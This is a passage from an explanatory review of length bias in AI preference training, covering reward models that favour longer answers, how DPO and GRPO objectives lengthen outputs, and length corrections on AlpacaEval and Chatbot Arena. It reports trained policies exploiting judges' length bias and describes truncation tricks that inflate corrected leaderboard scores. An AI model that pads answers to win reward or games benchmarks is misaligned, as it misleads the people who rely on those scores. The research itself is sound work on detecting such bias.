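The Stack run is good evidence that the reward model's training data caused the growth in output length there, because the reinforcement learning method was the same. Results from another reward model, trained on pairs labelled for harmlessness, also support this. Its scores fell slightly as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen the outputs.

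### How preference data teaches a reward model to favour length

The text labelled as better is slightly more often the longer one. Always picking the longer text would match the label in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of Stack pairs and 63.1 per cent of RLCD pairs. The RLCD figure can't reflect anyone's taste, since no annotator chose the replies.

This preference for length makes sense if longer answers tend to contain more of what people want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found some support for this in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative and as covering more viewpoints. These associations were small, and because they concern perceptions, they can't show that longer answers were more accurate. *Long-form RewardBench*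 (2026) has more short texts among its rejected answers but does not call this a bias, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer answers often contain more useful information.

The content of a pair is often hard to learn from. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data, recording the reward model's score for the chosen text minus its score for the rejected one. For most pairs this margin stayed near zero, which means the model never learned to score one text clearly above the other. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

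Noisy labels are one likely reason that accuracy on WebGPT was only 61.5 per cent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If each person has a settled preference, and each choice independently matches it with probability p, then two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A value of 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so even a perfect model of these people's preferences would match only four labels in five. The answers in that experiment differed in how they used stored information about the user, so the figure may not carry over to WebGPT.

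Length is easy to detect, and it predicts the label a little better than chance. A reward model that had learned nothing else from WebGPT would score the longer answer about 0.23 points higher on average, to match the 55.7 per cent of comparisons that the longer answer wins (1/(1 + e^−0.23) = 0.557). Its scores would depend entirely on length, even though choosing the longer answer would be wrong 44 per cent of the time. A slight preference for length in the labels can therefore become a strong correlation between length and score. Length accounts for more of the variation in a model's scores when the model has learned less about content.

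The reward models tended to score longer answers higher. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also grouped the training pairs by margin. The chosen text was mostly the longer one in pairs that the model confidently got right, and overwhelmingly the shorter one in pairs that it confidently got wrong. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where the policy gained least at a fixed length.

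RLCD fits this account less well. Balancing the pairs only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that length bias is harder to remove than a simple imbalance in the data would suggest. But the balanced model was still 73.1 per cent accurate, well above what length alone could achieve, so it may have learned real signs of helpfulness that are more common in longer replies.

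Later work found a similar gap between people and reward models for other surface features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. On average, the exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. In the data used to train such models, when only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators had picked that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that training magnifies such tendencies. The two averages don't give the size of the effect for length alone.

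### Whether people wanted the longer answers

If annotators really want longer answers, a reward model that favours them is working as intended. Singhal and colleagues note in the first version that human raters may legitimately prefer longer and more informative outputs, and that the length-target result doesn't necessarily show that the preference judgements are flawed.

The evaluations can't show how much of the gain came from length, because no person rated the trained policies' outputs and the simulated panel may share the reward model's length bias.

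The WebGPT runs give reason to doubt that all the extra length was useful. With rescaled rewards, the policy wrote 128 tokens on average and had a reward of −0.05. The standard policy wrote 230 tokens and had a reward of 0.25, yet the panel preferred it only 51 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. About 100 extra tokens had raised the reward without a detectable gain in quality. If the panel favours length, the longer answers may even have been slightly worse.

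That is length exploitation in the looser sense, but on this evidence it doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the panel still preferred the trained policy to the SFT baseline. There is less reason to suspect padding on RLCD. The policy with the stronger drift penalty wrote answers as long as the standard policy's and still lost 57 per cent of comparisons, so the standard policy must have improved in some other way too.

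The sample outputs in the paper include both useful and useless additions. The WebGPT baseline chose paper cups and plastic cups when asked which mixture a magnet can separate. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then explained in several sentences why the other options were wrong. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the baseline gave one sentence about muscle memory, while the trained policy wrote a long paragraph and concluded that it was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort". These few examples don't show how common either kind of addition was.

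Evidence from human readers is mixed. Chen and colleagues compared 1-to-100 ratings of different answers to the same prompt. Of the 12 text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the rating. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, after they adjusted for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. In later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model, the difference was 1.84 points.

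In their written feedback, 24 per cent of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7 per cent asked for a shorter one. The true shares may well be higher, because the automatic coding missed most such requests. These requests support the objection, but only for answers of the length people saw. The median answer in PRISM had 57 words, far fewer than the trained WebGPT policy typically wrote, and someone who wants more than 57 words may not want several times as many. Length also mattered more to people when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and less to those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations.

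A longer answer that people prefer may still not be better in the respect that matters most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but had no matching advantage on safety-critical measures. A reward model trained on those choices would accurately reflect the annotators' preferences and would still train a policy to write more without making its advice safer.

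### Length in newer preference data

The 2023 percentages describe small models and open datasets, and Singhal and colleagues cautioned that larger closed models might behave differently. Newer measurements still show a preference for longer answers, though it is often small. In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and neither length nor similarity in meaning was enough to tell them apart.

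The difference can be larger when a reward model chooses the answers. *PIKA* (2025) measured this on 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The chosen answers were 7.5 per cent longer than the rejected ones, and the reward model picked the longest candidate for 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with the 20 per cent expected if length made no difference. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, but it pools answers to different prompts, so comparing it with the 0.72 on WebGPT could be misleading. *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor, which is reasonable, but if a policy were trained on these choices, longer answers would still win more often than chance.

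Developers still treat length bias as a problem. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances its pairs by length and adds a length term when training reward models, so that the bias doesn't affect which data it selects. Such corrections can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded verbosity, while some state-of-the-art ones penalised it.

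## Length growth caused by the training objective: DPO and GRPO

The length-balanced Stack run suggested that the reward model caused longer answers, but the training objective, the formula that turns labels or scores into updates, can also make a policy write more, even if the judge doesn't reward length. DPO can do this because it sums a quantity over every token in a text, and GRPO can do it because it divides by the number of tokens.

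### Outputs twice as long as the training data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with DPO on two sets of human preferences. One was HH, a set of chatbot dialogues from Anthropic, and the other was TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. For a single preference pair, the DPO loss is

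loss = −log σ(m), where

m = β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The terms are:

- π(chosen) is the probability that the policy writes the chosen text in reply to the prompt.
- π_ref(chosen) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT baseline.
- β log[π / π_ref] is the text's "implicit reward", which is positive if training has made the text more probable.
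- m is the margin, the chosen text's implicit reward minus the rejected text's.
- σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) turns the margin into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- β sets the strength of the drift penalty. With a small β, the policy has to move further from the reference model to reach the same margin.

Chosen texts were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH (5 per cent longer) and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR (8 per cent longer). Yet the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. Policies trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers.

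Length doesn't always double. Park and colleagues also trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, where an LLM judge had ranked the answers. Average length rose only from 252 to 276, or 9 per cent.

### Adding a length term to the loss

To control the growth, Park and colleagues subtracted α points of reward for every token and reworked the DPO derivation with that penalty. The result is the same loss with one more term:

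loss = −log σ(m + α(|chosen| − |rejected|)),

where the bars mean length in tokens. The policy can't change the lengths of the texts in the training data, so the new term affects only how much each pair counts. The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so a pair's weight in the update is σ(−m) under ordinary DPO and

σ(−m − α(|chosen| − |rejected|))

with the length term. If the chosen text is longer, the number in the brackets is lower and so is the weight.

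Suppose the chosen text has 150 tokens, the rejected text has 50, and α is 0.01, a value the paper uses for HH. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so m is zero and ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5. The length term adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, which lowers the weight to σ(−1), or 0.27. If the 50-token text had been chosen instead, the weight would have risen to 0.73. A preference for the shorter text therefore gets 2.7 times the weight of a preference for the longer one.

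GPT-4 then compared 256 outputs from each policy with the dataset's chosen answers. At the same β, the length term made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so a similar win rate with much shorter ones suggests that most of the extra text had added little.

The gains looked larger when Park and colleagues compared policies that wrote answers of the same length. Policies trained with the length term and a small β had win rates close to 20 per cent higher on HH, and close to 15 per cent higher on TL;DR, than policies trained with ordinary DPO and a β large enough to keep answers short. The comparison changes both the length term and β, and a smaller β also lets the policy learn more from the pairs. It shows that a length term is a better way to keep answers short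 than a strong drift penalty.

In a longer run on HH, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the SFT baseline's answers and reached its best win rate within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. After that, length and drift kept increasing but the win rate didn't. With the length term, the win rate improved throughout two passes and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers a little over half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits GPT-4's bias and then fails to learn subtler features. But GPT-4 had no role in training on HH, so the policy could benefit from that bias without having learned to exploit it.

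### Why a small gap in the data became a large one in the outputs

Park and colleagues tested whether answers grow longer because the policy drifts from the reference model, and found only a weak correlation between length and KL divergence. A smaller β increases both, but policies trained with the length term could drift further than ordinary DPO policies while writing answers of the same length.

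They favour another explanation, that the implicit reward behaves differently on texts unlike the training data. It had little or no correlation with length on the original pairs, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on the policies' own answers. This resembles what happens when a policy moves beyond the texts on which a reward model is accurate.

Some of that correlation, though, is built into the measure. The tokens a policy generates are, on average, more probable under that policy than under the reference model, so each one tends to add to the implicit reward. Longer answers would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training never favoured length, which means the correlation is consistent with the explanation but can't establish it.

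*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes length growth in DPO to the sum over tokens. A text's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a small change per token adds up to a large one in a long text. If training raises the log probability of every token in a chosen text by 0.02 and leaves the rejected text unchanged, then with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.1 for a 50-token chosen text and 0.4 for a 200-token one.

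Lu and colleagues argue that pairs with long chosen texts therefore have inflated rewards and contribute more to the updates. The inflated margin m alone would reduce a pair's contribution, because the pair's weight σ(−m) falls as m rises. In the example, the weight is 0.475 for the short text and 0.401 for the long one. But the update also sums a contribution from each token, and the long text has four times as many tokens, so it still has about 3.4 times the influence if all tokens contribute equally. Raising the probability of a token in the middle of a text also lowers the probability of stopping there, so this influence could make outputs longer.

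Lu and colleagues tested their account on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen text was always the longer one in the first set and always the shorter one in the second. They report biased rewards in both. However, a policy trained only on pairs where the longer text was chosen could learn to prefer length under almost any objective, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the sum.

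Changing the objective while keeping the pairs the same is a better test. Lu and colleagues computed the margin from equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two texts, and reported much less verbosity than with DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changed how DPO calculates a text's probability so that length has less influence. Outputs became 10 to 40 per cent shorter and performance improved. These results support the idea that DPO amplifies a preference for length, but the preference could still come from the labels. Park and colleagues did not train on length-balanced pairs, which would have tested how much of the doubling depended on the 5 to 8 per cent gap.

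*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two common kinds of correction. One penalises length, as Park and colleagues do, and the other normalises by length. Averaging over tokens instead of summing removes the advantage that long texts have in DPO, but dividing by length causes a different problem in GRPO.

### How GRPO penalises long wrong answers less

GRPO samples a group of G texts for one prompt, scores each of them, and maximises

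J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ].

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in text i, and ρᵢₜ is the probability of its token t under the policy being updated, divided by the probability under the policy that wrote it. The clip limits how far one update can profit from changing that ratio. Aᵢ is the advantage, the text's reward compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

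Suppose that the judge gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the policy writes two correct answers and two wrong ones. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. GRPO then divides each by the length of the answer (the factor 1/G is the same for all four):

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 50 | +1 | +0.020 |
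| Correct, long | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Wrong, short | 50 | −1 | −0.020 |
| Wrong, long | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in the short one, so training discourages short wrong answers more. Among correct answers, training reinforces short ones more. The judge gave both wrong answers the same score, but dividing by length changes the update as if the judge had given −0.02 to the short one and −0.005 to the long one.

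Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying why reasoning models write more during reinforcement learning. They argue that the objective may account for some of the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training, which many researchers took as a sign of more advanced reasoning. They also found that all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked divide by length, although the PPO formula doesn't, so code can introduce a length bias even when the judge and the published method have none.

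### The correction and its measured effect

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Developers can divide by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. Every token in the two wrong answers above would then get the same penalty.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions. A program scored each answer 1 if the final result was correct and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer as reward rose under both objectives. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO kept length under control. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter, and the paper reports that it preserved reasoning performance. The paper shows the length differences in graphs but doesn't state their size in the text. Dr. GRPO removes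 both divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

The extra length in wrong answers isn't length exploitation, because the judge gives a wrong answer zero however long it is.

Later measurements suggest the effect can be small. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model's answers to 100 school-level mathematics questions before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at 212. This growth fits the theory, but wrong answers were already much longer before training, perhaps because harder questions take more working. A length gap between wrong and correct answers is therefore evidence of a biased objective only if it widened during training.

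*AMIR-GRPO* (2026) changed the objective to penalise long, low-scoring answers more heavily. The average wrong answer was 1 per cent shorter than with GRPO for one model (739 tokens, down from 748) and 3 per cent shorter for another (759, down from 781).

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a modest effect in GRPO. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that correct answers push the model towards shorter outputs, wrong answers push it towards longer ones, and their contributions to each update roughly balance. In GSPO, a related method, the limit on each update applies to whole answers instead of tokens. According to the paper, correct answers then come to dominate the updates, which makes answers progressively shorter.

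If the balance argument is right, training on only one kind of answer should make the bias easier to see. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found some evidence for this with a simpler fine-tuning method, where training on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, then repeated the experiment with the objective from Liu and colleagues. The performance trends stayed the same, so the length bias didn't explain them.

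*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces the bias but increases gradient variance, which makes updates noisier. Another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in a group have the same weight per unit of advantage. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several objectives and found that, with one small model, GRPO was among those under which wrong answers were much longer than correct ones.

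### Separating the judge from the objective

Researchers can test whether a judge affects length by changing the judge while keeping the objective fixed, as Gundersen and colleagues did with GRPO in the RadVLM runs. Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for DPO in *RLearner-LLM*. They trained models to explain the answers to exam questions, using automated judges to label the preference pairs. One set of labels came from a verifier, a language model that graded the explanations. Another combined the verifier's grade with a test of whether the explanation logically implied the correct answer. On biology questions, the SFT baseline took 19.9 seconds per explanation. After DPO, it took 5.8 to 6.6 seconds with the verifier's labels and 5.9 with the combined labels. Generation time is only a rough guide to length, but Bao and colleagues also describe the DPO outputs as more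 concise. Neither set of labels included a length penalty in these runs, so DPO doesn't make text longer with every set of labels.

Bao and colleagues conclude that the reward signal is at fault and DPO is not. Their experiment supports the claim about the reward signal better than the claim about DPO, because they used the same objective throughout and couldn't see what a different one would have done with the same labels.

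Measuring the objective's effect requires keeping the judge the same, as the comparisons of GRPO with Dr. GRPO and of DPO with its altered versions do. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on chest X-ray reports, using a reward that added together RadGraph-F1, a CheXbert score and a third clinical metric. The average score across seven metrics was 0.423 after GRPO and 0.453 after Dr. GRPO, while a baseline with only supervised fine-tuning scored 0.440. The choice of objective therefore decided whether reinforcement learning did better or worse than the baseline. The published comparison doesn't include report lengths, so it can't show whether length was involved. Similarly, the growth in reports after preference optimisation with GREEN, which *RadMatch* cites, can't by itself show how much was due to the judge rather than the objective.

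Changing only the judge or only the objective can still miss an interaction between them. In an invented example, a baseline writes 100 tokens, and researchers train four policies from it:

| Judge | Tokens after GRPO | Tokens after Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Scores facts only | 130 | 105 |
| Scores facts and length | 220 | 160 |

Replacing the fair judge with the length-biased one adds 90 tokens under GRPO but 55 under Dr. GRPO. Switching from Dr. GRPO to GRPO adds 25 tokens with the fair judge and 60 with the biased one. The judge's effect depends on the objective, so no single share of the growth can be attributed to the judge. The same may well be true of DPO, since its sum over tokens can magnify a small preference for length in the labels.

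## AlpacaEval: a leaderboard that longer answers could climb

Developers also use LLM judges to rank finished models, and a judge biased toward length can rank a wordy model above a better one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested three judges for this bias, using 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten that made the same five points. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

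Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 per cent), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7 per cent). All three declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they weren't picking at random when they failed.

Because the content was the same, this is direct evidence of length bias in Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did far better, but with only 23 answers its true failure rate could be as high as 28 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). A repeated list is also easy to notice. AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard judged by GPT-4 models, soon provided evidence about less obvious ways to lengthen an answer.

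### From pairwise choices to a win rate

AlpacaEval began as a quick test for the developers of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The evaluated model and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and an LLM judge compares each pair of answers, which appear in random order. In version 2.0, the baseline and the judge are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The judge outputs the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. A model compared with itself scores 50.

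The developers controlled for the order of the answers but not for their length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that human annotators had shown a similar bias towards longer answers. The *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, an index of Python software, reports that when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, people preferred the longer one 64 per cent of the time and an early GPT-4 judge did so 68 per cent of the time. It also reports that always picking the longer answer matched the majority human choice in 62.2 per cent of cases, while a single annotator matched the majority of the others in only 65.7 per cent.

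The same rule was clearly worse at ranking models than at predicting which answer people picked. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.27 with the ranking from human choices, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. Both correlations are rough because they cover only nine models.

### One model, three requests for length

Dubois and colleagues tested how far an unchanged model could rise on the leaderboard when they added an instruction to the prompt, asking either for as much detail as possible or for a concise answer with all the necessary information. Each cell in the table gives the raw win rate, then the win rate after their correction for length.

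| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's standard score is 50 because it is also the baseline. Its raw win rate nearly tripled from the concise prompt to the verbose one. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its raw win rate to 24.4, just above the 23.6 of the leaderboard's main GPT-4 entry. After the correction, the verbose Claude 2.1 scored 30.3 and the GPT-4 entry scored 38.1.

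The correction shrank the gap between Mixtral's highest and lowest win rates from 10.9 points to 0.7, but Claude 2.1's only from 15.2 to 12.1. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality. Unlike in the repetitive-list test, the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so a detailed answer may have contained something useful that the concise one left out.

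### Reading the win rate at zero length difference

The correction uses a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x],

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss.

- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the evaluated model m and the baseline b.
- The length term contains Δ, the length of the model's answer minus the baseline's, divided by s, the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so going from twice to three times the baseline's length has less effect than going from equal length to twice. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length for this model.
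- The instruction term contains γ_x, the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline. The ψ coefficients let a model be relatively better or worse on difficult instructions.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once from all the models together, then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the others' scores. To get the corrected win rate, they set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predictions over all the instructions:

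corrected win rate = 100 × average of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x].

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 shows the size of the effect. Its answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's (1,140 against 2,049 on average), and removing the length term raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. The real fit varies by instruction, but treating all instructions as alike gives a rough estimate of each term. The inverse of σ is the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which is −1.67 for a probability of 0.158 and −0.84 for 0.302. The model term is therefore about −0.84, and the length term is the remaining −0.83. By this estimate, shorter answers accounted for about half of GPT-4's deficit in log-odds.

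The correction lowered some models' ranks. A version of Mistral named for its combination of DPO and best-of-16 sampling wrote answers with an average length of 2,616. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues found the largest drops in rank among open models that had undergone preference training, which they consider consistent with those models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. But answers also doubled in length in Park and colleagues' DPO runs, which didn't use AlpacaEval, so the drops in rank alone don't establish exploitation.

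### Gaming the correction

This kind of regression creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers would lose nearly every comparison, but the regression would attribute those losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%.

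They added a mild penalty on large values of φ so that the model term would account for poor results first. This lowered the win rate of the truncated answers to 12.2, still more than three times the raw figure.

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval also compares its regression with two simpler corrections. One averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. It was easy to exploit, since truncating answers raised the score by 40.8 points. The other divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised that score by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but the regression score changed less when models were asked to be verbose and agreed more closely with human rankings.

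### Agreement with voters who also favour length

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's rankings with human rankings from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They measured agreement with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order. Length control raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

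Agreement was lower among the best models. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the Arena, found a correlation of 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval on 20 top models, close to the 0.913 for MT-bench, a smaller benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. LMSYS was introducing a competing benchmark at the time, but a lower figure is plausible anyway because strong models are harder to rank.

Arena voters are an imperfect standard because they favour length too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) added style features to the Bradley–Terry regression that turns Arena votes into model scores. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The other features are the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

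After LMSYS put the features on a common scale, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the scale is in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than usual relative to its rival would win 56 per cent of otherwise even contests. That is a modest advantage in a single vote, but it moved some models a long way in the ranking:

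| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. When LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, but it fell to 0.031 when length was added to the regression. Longer answers presumably tend to contain more lists, so if the regression includes only one of the two features, its coefficient picks up part of the other's effect.

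The Arena ranking that Dubois and colleagues used predated style control, so it still rewarded length. Even so, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval brought the two rankings closer together, most likely because the GPT-4 judge had given length more weight than Arena voters did. If so, the rise to 0.98 is evidence that the judge's weight was too high, but it doesn't establish that the right weight is zero, because a partial correction might have agreed with the voters even better.

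The Arena has other problems as a standard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores, and argues that unequal access to Arena data lets some developers overfit to the Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. Better agreement with voters also doesn't establish that a judge measures the right thing. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

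### Content that needs space

Setting the length difference to zero can also remove credit for useful content. Suppose a model matches the baseline on easy questions, with answers of equal length, and wins 80 per cent of comparisons on hard ones because it writes complete derivations at twice the length. If half the questions are hard, its raw win rate is 65 per cent. All the extra wins come from longer answers, so unless the instruction term accounts for them, the regression attributes them to length and the corrected win rate is close to 50 per cent. LMSYS raises the same problem for step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

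*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) argues that length affects win rates mainly by changing how much information an answer contains. Its alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range, so no regression has to predict what the judge would choose between texts of similar length. This matters most for a model whose answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, because few of its comparisons have a length difference near zero. The regression's corrected win rate then depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Singhal and colleagues ran into a similar shortage on WebGPT.

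Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-length comparison is a simplifying assumption, but the correction doesn't penalise every long answer. Because φ is specific to each model, a model whose long answers win no more often than its short ones has a φ near zero and keeps roughly its raw win rate. The corrected win rates also agree more closely with Arena voters, which suggests that, for most models, the correction removed little that people valued.

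This reply doesn't help the model with the long derivations, because their length and content increase together and votes and token counts can't separate the two. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and proposes randomised trials in which researchers would vary the length themselves. AlpacaEval's maintainers made the length-controlled win rate the default but kept publishing the raw one, so readers can at least see which models' scores change most under the correction.

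### Length control in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest. Its last official leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software vendor Klu. The length correction was also fitted to a particular judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that newer judges differ in whether they prefer padded text at all, so developers who switch judges need to fit the length term again.

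Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still adjusts for style. In 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. In August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to ranking search-equipped models with the ordinary regression, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. An adjustment fitted to one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another. The style-controlled ranking for text was still in use in 2026. andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public copy was missing a recent model, and a maintainer added it.

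In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression after finding new biases in votes from a different kind of session. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage a model gets when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

Agent Arena, a newer leaderboard that went live in June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models on longer tasks by what users do, such as downloading a file, retrying a request or expressing disapproval. Length may still affect whether users disapprove or retry, so the switch from votes to behaviour doesn't remove length bias by itself.

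## Padded and truncated answers: which current judges still prefer length

Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of content by editing an answer and recording which version a judge prefers. They either add words without adding content, as Zheng and colleagues did with their repeated lists, or remove content.

The 2024 paper *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* describes what padding and truncation change by dividing the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as trustworthiness. Information mass depends on length, and the paper represents it by conditional entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of an answer given the prompt. Surprising words therefore count for more than predictable ones. A word with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with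 a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10.

Repeating a sentence adds little information mass because the repeat is easy to predict, while an irrelevant anecdote adds a lot, even though the reader may have no use for it. A judge that rewards information mass would therefore give little credit for repetition but could still reward other kinds of padding.

### Fifty padded pairs and 25 truncated ones

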